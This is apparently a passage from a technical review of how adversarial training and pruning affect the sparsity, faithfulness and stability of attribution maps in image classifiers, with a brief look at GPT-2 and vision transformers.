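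### Gradient norms and sparsity in trained networks

In experiments that go beyond the theorem in the same paper, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets, with five seeds each, and examined published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and raised the share of gradient components below a fixed threshold. Even small budgets had this effect, with accuracy close to that of standard training.

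Neither measurement establishes sparsity by itself, because a network could achieve both by shrinking its whole gradient evenly. The paper therefore adds the Hoyer measure, which, like the Gini index, is unaffected by the map's overall scale:

$$H(\phi) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\phi\|_1 / \|\phi\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

This measure is 0 when all $d$ attributions are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. In the example with 400 weak features, it is 0.27 for the standard model and 1 for the $\ell_\infty$-trained one. The change was much smaller on real images. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the measure rose from about 0.12 after standard training to 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the paper's own objective. A histogram for ResNet-50 shows that few gradient components are exactly zero after adversarial training, but many more are close to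 zero than after standard training.

Two control experiments on ResNet-18 support the dual-norm explanation. Stronger weight decay without attacks barely changed the Hoyer measure. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget changed the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, but the Hoyer measure stayed about the same or fell slightly. The gain in sparsity therefore seems specific to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as the linear case predicts, although nobody has proved this for deep networks.

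None of this tests faithfulness. In one illustration, Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The adversarially trained networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's. Since a map can be tidy even for a class that isn't in the picture, its tidiness is no evidence that the network has found the right object.

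### Methods that look beyond the local gradient

The $\ell_1$ penalty acts on the gradient with respect to the pixels, close to the training images. Other attribution methods use information from further away. Most of the dimmed images on the Integrated Gradients path lie far outside any usual perturbation budget, and SmoothGrad's usual noise is much larger than a common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. In a one-layer network, this distance doesn't change which features receive zero attribution, but in a deep network the gradient at those distant inputs may behave quite differently.

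Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer, which an attack on the pixels constrains only indirectly. LIME and RISE blank out whole regions of the image, a change many times larger than the attacker could make. The theories therefore don't predict sparser maps from these three methods. This fits the localisation results of Nourelahi and colleagues, where only gradient-based methods scored significantly higher on robust networks.

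## What experiments find when standard and adversarially trained models are compared

The theories of sparsity do not establish whether the sparser maps point to the right pixels. Researchers can test this by training the same architecture on the same data with and without adversarial training and comparing the resulting maps. In most of these comparisons, adversarial training makes gradient maps more faithful as well as sparser, but the gain is sometimes very small and usually comes with a loss of accuracy.

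### Accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels

People who read a Vanilla Gradient map assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with DiffROAR, a variant of ROAR. They rank each image's pixels by the size of the gradient. They then train one new network on images that keep only the top $k$% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$%, with all other pixels set to zero. The score is the difference in test accuracy:

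$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%\text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%\text{ kept})$$

If the two new networks reach 70% and 55%, the score is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification than those with large gradients.

Shah and colleagues averaged five runs at each of several values of $k$ between 5% and 100%. The standard networks' results varied widely between datasets:

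- On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a fully connected network with two hidden layers scored above zero at every level below 100%.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of network mostly did no better than a random ranking, or than the weights of a linear model, which are the same for every image.
- On CIFAR-10 (with a ResNet-50) and on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes (with a ResNet-18), the scores were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%.

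Adversarially trained networks did much better than standard ones. Their scores were positive at every level below 100% on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, and they avoided the standard networks' failure on the two photograph datasets. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network. Training with either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks had this effect, and larger attack budgets raised the scores on all four datasets.

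DiffROAR avoids the confidence problem of Deletion and Insertion because its score is calculated from the accuracy of new networks, not the original network's output. It still has ROAR's weakness, but here that works against robust networks, because useful pixels that a robust network doesn't use end up in the bottom set, where a new network can use them and lower the score. Another bias could favour robust networks, since their maps tend to trace the object and a new network might identify the class from the outline of the remaining pixels. Shah and colleagues found broadly similar results without retraining, when no network could learn such outlines, which suggests that outlines are not the whole explanation. But those results were less consistent across architectures.

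### A dataset in which the relevant pixels are known

On real photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network ought to use. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, whose images consist of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines, which carries no information. The digit appears at random in the top or bottom block.

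Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The standard networks' gradient maps still highlighted both the digit and the line pattern, while the maps of networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard network's gradient marks every place where a digit could appear, including places where the given image has none. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. Standard networks trained on these images produced maps that highlighted the digit and left the line pattern dark, consistent with their hypothesis.

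Leakage can also be proven to occur in a simplified setting. Each input is divided into blocks. The signal appears in one block in the first half, and the second half contains only noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear and zero in the second half. The gradient therefore identifies the blocks that matter across the dataset, but not the one that matters for a given input.

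A version with ten numbers in place of blocks shows how adversarial training can remove the leak. One of the first five numbers equals the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the other nine are zero. The function $F(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly with a margin of 1, and its gradient is 1 for all five numbers. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.35 can shift all five at once, which lowers the margin by 1.75 and flips the prediction. A function that ignores small values resists this attack. One example adds up, over the first five numbers,

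$$g(x_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35)$$

which is zero whenever $x_i$ lies between $-0.35$ and $0.35$. The margin is now 0.65 on the original input and 0.30 under attack. The gradient is 1 for the number that carries the signal and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues trained wide networks on this dataset and found the same contrast. The standard network's gradient was spread evenly over the five possible positions, while the network trained with a budget of 0.35 clearly highlighted the right one.

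The standard network's gradient is still a correct slope, because changing one of the empty positions would change the output. The mistake is to read that slope as the feature's contribution to the output. For the standard function above, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes $y$ to the signal and 0 to everything else, so in this example a different attribution method solves the problem without retraining. This may not work on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block isn't blank. But the example shows that a poor DiffROAR score for Vanilla Gradient doesn't mean every attribution method fails on the same network.

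### Faithfulness, accuracy and the perturbation budget

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found a trade-off in small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where larger budgets made maps more faithful but networks less accurate. They trained networks against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of gradually increasing strength and scored two kinds of map: the gradient of the loss, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. They used ROAR and its counterpart KAR (Keep And Retrain), which replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so the retrained network should lose little accuracy if the map is good. They subtracted the result for a random ranking from each score.

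The scores rose with the training budget and fell almost steadily as accuracy on unmodified images increased. The one exception was the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks under KAR. Gradient × Input scored higher than the plain gradient.

The budget affects both accuracy and map quality, so this trade-off doesn't show that accuracy itself makes maps worse. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would have to vary it at a fixed budget, for example with larger networks or more training data. The standard network in this experiment was also weak, with 73.6% accuracy.

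At a given accuracy, $\ell_2$ adversarial training tended to do better under ROAR and $\ell_\infty$ training under KAR. Kim and colleagues infer that maps from $\ell_2$-trained networks are better at finding the most important pixels, and those from $\ell_\infty$-trained networks at finding unimportant ones. Visually, the $\ell_\infty$ maps were very sparse but broken up, while the $\ell_2$ maps were smoother and less sparse, in line with the dual-norm argument.

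*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) used that argument to design attacks so that training against them produces maps with a chosen structure. The basic variant is adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In the second, called elastic net, the attacker can change each pixel freely up to a threshold, beyond which changes are penalised quadratically. Training against this attack corresponds to penalising a combination of the gradient's absolute and squared values. The third variant penalises whole patches of the gradient, which should concentrate the map on a few connected regions.

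They trained EfficientNet image classifiers on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and averaged DiffROAR over nine levels of $k$ and three initialisations. The main results, for attacks with a single step, are:

| Training | DiffROAR (points) | Gini index | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.81 | 0.465 | 89.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.567 | 90.5 |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.620 | 84.1 |
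| ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.655 | 78.9 |
| Elastic net, best setting | 3.24 | 0.574 | 87.7 |

At the smallest budget, faithfulness and accuracy both improved, so the trade-off in Kim and colleagues' networks isn't universal. At larger budgets, the maps kept getting sparser while DiffROAR fell back almost to the standard network's level. This conflicts with Shah and colleagues' finding that larger budgets always helped. With the patch variant, DiffROAR fell further, to 0.40 at the strongest setting. These differences are small and the table gives no spread between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the results don't support using map sparsity as a substitute for faithfulness.

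Gong and colleagues also used artificial images in which they knew which areas revealed an object's location and which revealed its class. When only the class areas counted as relevant, $\ell_\infty$ training raised the map's precision (the share of highlighted pixels that were relevant) from 16% to 31% and its recall (the share of relevant pixels that were highlighted) from 44% to 65%. When the location areas also counted, precision and recall both fell, because the sparser maps omitted much of those areas. This omission is a fault only if the network was using the location, which can't be determined from the artificial labels.

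### Stability under small changes to the image

Adversarial training keeps a network's predictions steady near each training image, but it doesn't directly require the gradient to be steady. For a network with a single layer, $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on how much the Vanilla Gradient map can change. The map is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so moving from $x$ to a nearby image $x'$ changes it by

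$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| = \big|H'(w \cdot x') - H'(w \cdot x)\big|\, \|w\|$$

The difference between the two slopes is at most the largest curvature of $H$ times the distance between $w \cdot x$ and $w \cdot x'$. That distance is in turn at most $\|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$, which gives

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \;\le\; \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

The logistic function's curvature never exceeds about 0.096. If $\|w\| = 2$ and the image changes by a length of 0.1, the map can change by at most about 0.04. Halving the weights lowers this limit to about 0.01. Integrated Gradients has a similar limit, with an additional term for the slope of $H$ and a curvature term that grows with the distance from the baseline.

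The result makes it plausible that training methods that reduce curvature stabilise maps, but it covers a very restricted case. In a one-layer network, every Vanilla Gradient map is a multiple of $w$, so a new image can rescale the map but not change its pattern. The result therefore doesn't cover the pattern changes that make a deep network's maps confusing. The derivation also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

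Bhusal and colleagues then compared three versions of each network:

- a standard network;
- a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks;
- an adversarially trained network with a smoothing block, which blurs the feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block, recombines the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps.

The evaluation used 1,000 test images per dataset, all classified correctly by all three versions of the model. The table shows the Vanilla Gradient results in the order standard, adversarial, and adversarial with smoothing. Output instability is the Relative Output Stability score, where lower is better.

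| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Output instability | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 → 80.3 | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 → 80.8 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 → 70.8 → 66.6 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 |

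Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset and more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. It also raised output instability on every dataset, by 5% to 19%. Part of that increase may come from the score's formula rather than from less stable maps, and Bhusal and colleagues don't separate the two.

Smoothing helped less than the overall claim of restored stability suggests. It removed more than half of the added instability on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. When Bhusal and colleagues placed the smoothing block later in the CIFAR-10 network, instability was slightly higher than without smoothing. The best filter also varied. On ImageNette, filters that took the mean or median of neighbouring values reduced instability below the standard network's. With Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the median filter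 raised instability from 9.19 to 11.94.

The adversarially trained ImageNette network was barely robust. Its training attack had a budget of 1/255 and took 20 steps of 2/255 each. Because every step was twice the budget, the attack pushed each pixel straight to the edge of the allowed range, which left little room for refinement. Under the test attack, whose budget Bhusal and colleagues don't state, the network classified 12.2% of images correctly, compared with 1.6% for the standard network. The test attack overturned about five in six of the adversarially trained network's correct predictions, compared with a third or less on the other two datasets. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified ImageNette images by 25.5 points and added little robustness, so the network's small increase in sparsity is weak evidence of what effective adversarial training does to attribution maps of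 larger photographs.

The ROAD results are mixed as well. With Vanilla Gradient, adversarial training improved faithfulness only on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. Even the increases should be interpreted cautiously, because ROAD scores also improve when a network's predictions change after less evidence is removed. On any single network, switching from Vanilla Gradient to Integrated Gradients had a larger effect than adversarial training did.

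Retraining a network can also change its maps. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different random seeds and with 10% of the training data exchanged. Adversarial training made the two networks' maps more alike, and elastic net had the largest effect. Because structural similarity gives sparse maps higher scores, they also compared the locations of the highest-ranked pixels, and these overlapped more too. The robust networks' maps were also harder to alter with an attack aimed at the map.

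### Agreement with people

Nourelahi and colleagues used localisation scores, but researchers can also compare a map with where people look when they classify an image. Gong and colleagues did this using a collection of bird photographs with recordings of experts' gaze as they identified the species. The experts often concentrated on one part of the bird, such as the head, while the standard network's gradient map covered the whole body.

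To bring the gradient maps closer to the experts' gaze maps, Gong and colleagues added the gaze maps to the training objective. The attack penalised the network's sensitivity in areas where experts rarely looked. The perturbation had the opposite sign where they looked most, which encouraged sensitivity there. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gaze and gradient maps rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

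This experiment doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training makes networks rely on the parts of an image that people look at, because here the gaze maps were the training target. That also makes agreement with gaze a weaker check on the network. Training may have shrunk the gradient outside the head while the network still relies on the rest of the bird, since the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the image. A more direct test would be to remove the head and the body in turn and record how the prediction changes.

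Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the Vanilla Gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without revealing which network had produced each map. For each map, the students rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification based on the map.

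| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the standard network's. Several described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharp but incomplete.

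The students preferred cleaner maps, but their trust followed the maps' appearance rather than the networks' performance. They trusted the adversarially trained networks a point more than the standard ones, although the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets. The students didn't have to predict what a network would do or find its mistakes, so their ratings are no evidence that cleaner maps help people do either. People are worse off if a tidy map makes them trust a less accurate classifier when a noisy one would have left them sceptical.

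### Language models and vision transformers

Adversarial training has to work differently for text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) instead perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a language model. He continued training GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on one billion tokens of web text, with and without these attacks. The attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the adversarially trained model's by 0.36.

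The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Both models succeeded on more than 99% of the prompts, so a difference in ability can't explain a difference in their attributions.

Elimadi attributed the answer to internal features rather than to the words of the prompt. For each model, he trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's internal activations from a small selection of 12,288 learned features. A feature's attribution combines the gradient of the answer score with the change in that feature's activation when the two names in the prompt are swapped. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 343 in the standard model. Retraining the autoencoders with two other seeds gave counts of 280 and 262 for the robust model and 363 and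 341 for the standard model.

This result differs from sparsity in an input map. The scores belong to features in the middle of the network rather than to words in the prompt, and one feature can draw on many words. The two models have separately trained autoencoders, so a feature in one has no counterpart in the other, and the counts depend partly on how well each autoencoder fits its model. The attribution also wasn't more concentrated among the robust model's active features. The 276 features were 23.1% of the 1,196 active in the robust model, while the 343 were 21.3% of the 1,612 active in the standard one. The robust model had fewer active features to share the attribution. On a second task, choosing a plausible later year, the count was 90 in the standard model and 63 in the robust one, but the robust model was also worse at the task.

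Fewer features didn't always mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components and measured how many it took to reproduce the model's behaviour on the name task. To recover 70% of the behaviour, the standard model needed 512 connections and the robust model 1,000. Both needed 1,000 to recover 85%. To recover 90%, the robust model needed 1,000 and the standard model 4,000, and to recover 95%, they needed 2,000 and 16,000. The gap at 95% is less secure because the robust model's recovery drops back to 92% with 4,000 connections. It stays above 95% only from 8,000 connections on, which is half the standard model's number rather than an eighth.

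Work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, covers related but different questions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes networks fine-tuned on common distortions such as blur, without a worst-case attacker. These networks tended to reach the correct answer in an earlier layer, but their gains didn't carry over to other kinds of distortion. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links large learning rates to more localised attributions, but also to less stable training. If the robust and standard networks in a comparison have different learning rates, an effect of the learning rate could therefore be mistaken for an effect of adversarial training.

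Results from images may not transfer to other data. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that the patterns a robust network learns often make sense to people in images but not in other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Nielsen and colleagues used medical datasets but no adversarially trained network, so their comparison can't show whether the results hold for medical images.

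### Which improvements carry over

Sparser attributions are the most consistent effect of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. Bhusal and colleagues found this effect on every dataset they tested, with both Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, and Chalasani and colleagues had reported it earlier. Its size depends on how strong the training was. On ImageNette, Bhusal and colleagues' weakly robust network gained only 0.02 on the Gini index, while Gong and colleagues' networks gained between 0.10 and 0.19. The architectures differed, but the larger gains show that the effect also occurs on large photographs.

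The evidence that adversarial training makes attributions more faithful is strongest on CIFAR-10, where robust networks score better on DiffROAR, ROAR and ROAD. On Fashion-MNIST, DiffROAR improved but ROAD didn't, and on ImageNette the result depends on the budget and the attribution method. Suwal and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments are also less favourable to adversarial training. The results for stability depend even more on the measure. When Bhusal and colleagues compared maps under noise, robust networks were more stable than standard ones on every dataset, but when they divided the difference between maps by the change in the output, the same networks were less stable on every dataset.

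These findings mainly concern gradient-based maps, and Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether they extend to methods such as LIME and SHAP. A developer who needs a robust network anyway will probably also get more faithful gradient maps. If better maps are the only goal, the developer is better off changing the attribution method, which doesn't affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, replacing Vanilla Gradient with Integrated Gradients on the standard network raised the ROAD score from 0.20 to 0.42, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.23 and lowered accuracy by ten points.

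## How pruning changes attributions

Pruning limits how many weights stay nonzero but, unlike adversarial training, doesn't penalise a network's sensitivity to its pixels, so any improvement in the maps must be indirect. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, propose that pruning removes redundant pathways and makes the network rely on a smaller set of essential features. The implicit argument is that fewer weights leave fewer active paths from the pixels to the output, which makes the function smoother, which in turn makes its gradient cleaner. None of these steps holds in general. In experiments, light pruning sometimes improves the maps and very heavy pruning usually makes them worse, but training after pruning may partly explain both results.

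### A network whose map becomes denser after pruning

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.5x_2), \qquad F = h_1 - 2h_2$$

For positive inputs, both hidden units are active. The gradient for an input is then a sum over the paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights:

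$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = 3 - 2 \times 1 = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$$

The Vanilla Gradient map is $(1, 0)$, with a Gini index of 0.5, the highest possible for two features. The gradient for $x_2$ is 0 because its two paths to the output, through $h_1$ and $h_2$, cancel. Magnitude pruning first removes the smallest of the six weights, the 0.5 between $x_2$ and $h_2$. This leaves only the path through $h_1$, so the gradient for $x_2$ becomes 1. The map changes to $(1, 1)$ and the Gini index falls to 0. The length of the gradient also grows from 1 to 1.41, so the output is more sensitive to small changes in the input.

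The size of a feature's gradient can never exceed the sum of its absolute path products. Deleting weights while the others stay fixed can lower this limit but not raise it. For $x_2$, the limit falls from 2 to 1. The gradient can still grow within the limit, as it does here, and further training can enlarge the surviving weights and raise the limit again. Pruning guarantees a zero gradient only when it cuts all of a feature's paths. Also deleting the weight between $x_2$ and $h_1$ would do this for $x_2$, and the map would return to $(1, 0)$.

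Cutting every path from an input is much harder in an image network. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so each colour value away from the image's edge passes through 576 weights. If pruning removed 90% of them, about 58 would remain. The filters also slide over the whole image, so deleting a weight affects the object and the background alike. Pruning can remove a detector for a pattern that occurs mostly in backgrounds, but it can't make the network ignore pixels just because they are in the background. This fits Chalasani and colleagues' finding that penalising the weights of convolutional networks did little to make their attribution maps sparser.

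### Pruning for one image at a time

Removing paths can clean up a gradient if the choice of paths depends on the image. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, prune a trained network separately for each image and use the gradient of what is left as the attribution map. They remove individual neurons, where a neuron is one detector at one position in the image. Each neuron gets the score

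$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\, n_i \right|$$

where $n_i$ is its activation. The score estimates how much the output would change without the neuron, and those with the lowest scores go first.

Roughly half of the neurons could be removed without changing the output. Some of these removals are trivial, since a ReLU neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the output or the gradient. As pruning continued, the attribution maps shifted from the background towards the object, and their ROAR results improved. With 95% of the neurons removed, the results worsened again because the network had also lost important neurons.

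This experiment supports the middle part of the proposed mechanism, but ordinary pruning can't work the same way because it applies one mask to every image, and a weight that contributes nothing to one prediction may be essential to another. Khakzar and colleagues also note that their maps no longer show the original network's local sensitivity. The cleaner gradient comes from a smaller network built separately for each image.

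### The effect of training after pruning

Most pruned networks are trained further to recover their accuracy, and this training can also change the attribution maps. Separating the effects of pruning and further training requires four networks: the original, the original with the same amount of extra training, the pruned network before further training, and the pruned network after it. A study that compares only the original and the final pruned network measures the combined effect.

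*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests four pruning methods, at levels from 5% to 95%, on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 classifiers of chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. L1 pruning removes the smallest weights, and random pruning ignores their size. Khalid and colleagues applied these two methods to fully trained classifiers and did no further training. SNIP keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive, and GraSP keeps those that best preserve the flow of gradients during training. For these two, they chose which weights to keep in a network trained on ImageNet, then trained those weights on the medical images.

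Khalid and colleagues measured the faithfulness of Grad-CAM maps with a version of AOPC that divides each drop in probability by the starting probability, which reduces the effect of the model's confidence. Faithfulness stayed fairly steady at all levels of pruning with SNIP and GraSP. It collapsed at high weight sparsity with L1 pruning, and fell almost to zero soon after pruning began with random pruning. They conclude that methods that use gradients to choose which weights to prune preserve the maps better. But they acknowledge that only the SNIP and GraSP networks had further training, so the choice of weights may not be the reason.

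An older experiment suggests that removing small weights does less harm if the network is then trained further. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned a ResNet-50 by magnitude in rounds of 20%, with fine-tuning after each round. Accuracy matched the original network's while at least 16.8% of the weights remained, and interpretability didn't decline until accuracy did. They measured interpretability by how well individual neurons match concepts people recognise, not by attribution maps, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about attributions.

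Khalid and colleagues trace the poor Grad-CAM maps to vanishing gradients. The table shows what share of the gradients used to compute these maps were below 0.0001 in the chest X-ray networks at 95% weight sparsity.

| Pruning method | Training after pruning | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.2 | 65.5 |
| SNIP | Yes | 30.0 | 76.2 |
| GraSP | Yes | 76.3 | 93.3 |
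| L1 | No | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Random | No | 96.5 | 97.9 |

Pruning left hardly any gradient in the networks without further training, contrary to the hope that it would leave a cleaner one. But the figures don't fully explain the bad maps. Khalid and colleagues rescale every Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would push more of them below the threshold without changing the map. In DenseNet-121, the share of gradients below the threshold was nearly as high with GraSP as with random pruning, yet GraSP's maps stayed faithful, so the pattern among the remaining gradients must matter too.

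### Improvements after light pruning

Suwal and colleagues report the most direct evidence that pruning helps. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, removed the smallest weights across the whole network, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained, repeating this until 70% of the weights were gone. The procedure removes individual weights, although their conclusion calls it structured pruning. Accuracy was 84.2% without pruning and between 83.1% and 85.6% at the five pruning levels.

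Pruning made the attribution maps sparser. Sparsity, measured with the Gini index, was highest at about 10% pruning for Vanilla Gradient and 20% for Integrated Gradients. Vanilla Gradient's faithfulness, measured with ROAD, improved most at 20% pruning and stayed above the unpruned network's level afterwards. Integrated Gradients' faithfulness hardly changed up to 20% pruning and was highest at 50 to 70%.

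The Integrated Gradients result doesn't fit the advice in the paper's summary, where Suwal and colleagues recommend light to moderate pruning and warn that aggressive pruning undermines interpretability. They base the warning on other evidence, including maps that looked noisier again at 50% pruning and above. They also used CRAFT, a method that groups a network's internal activations into visual concepts, to study the class "parachute". The main concepts in the unpruned network were coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. This was a visual comparison for a single class, so it is weak evidence about the other nine.

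Heavy pruning may have raised the ROAD scores simply by making the network less tolerant of missing pixels. Scoring a random map on each network would test this. Accuracy also varied by 2.5 points between pruning levels without a clear trend, which suggests that some of the variation is due to chance. The maps may vary by chance too.

People also seem to prefer maps from moderately pruned networks. In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) gave Mechanical Turk participants 37,500 tasks with networks compressed by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 32, which leave between half and about 3% of the parameters. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that lower compression improved a VGG network's explanations and higher compression made them worse. Suwal and colleagues add that the networks in *Less is More*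 were not fine-tuned, so further training can't explain the improvement. But the participants judged how understandable the maps were, not how faithful.

Merkle and colleagues also found "sweet spots", pruning levels at which both accuracy and perceived explainability improved. Cassano and colleagues looked for such levels in networks trained on ImageNet, this time using localisation scores, which measured how much of a map's total attribution, and how many of its highest-ranked pixels, fell inside hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They found a sweet spot at 15% weight sparsity for ResNet-18 and at 25.8% for ResNet-50. Of the transformers, Swin had only a partial one, at 50%, and ViT-B/32 had none. As pruning continued and accuracy fell, localisation held steady or improved in the two ResNets but mostly declined in the transformers.

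Some of these sweet spots may be due to chance, since a search over many pruning levels will usually find one where two noisy scores happen to rise together. In a separate test of how well the pruned networks recognise distorted images, Cassano and colleagues report sweet spots for ResNet-18 on silhouettes at pruning steps 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Peaks this scattered look more like random variation than an optimum. Repeating the pruning with several seeds would show which peaks persist.

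### Worse localisation at unchanged accuracy

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*. They argue that a smaller network must fit its decision procedure into less space and relies on shortcuts that people find hard to interpret. They removed 60% or 90% of the weights of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it for 10 epochs and compared its Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

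They also tested a remedy, an extra training term that penalises differences between the pruned network's map $M_s$ and the original network's map $M_t$ during fine-tuning:

$$L + \beta \left\| \frac{M_s}{\|M_s\|_2} - \frac{M_t}{\|M_t\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the version that randomly leaves out some feature maps when it computes $M_s$ and $M_t$. The localisation score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pixel on the object ranks above a random pixel off it. The peak score comes from the Pointing Game, using the outlines instead of boxes.

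| Network | Accuracy (%) | Localisation score | Peak score (%) | Similarity to original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.37 | 81.64 | 91.90 | – |
| 60% pruned | 73.31 | 76.01 | 91.21 | 0.975 |
| 60% pruned, with extra term | 73.32 | 80.88 | 91.78 | 0.981 |
| 90% pruned | 70.38 | 75.43 | 90.39 | 0.925 |
| 90% pruned, with extra term | 70.46 | 80.63 | 90.93 | 0.939 |

Pruning 60% of the weights left accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the localisation score by 5.6 points, and the extra term recovered most of that drop. The damage looks smaller in the other two columns. The peak score fell by only 0.7 points, and the pruned network's maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original network's maps, where 1 means identical up to scale.

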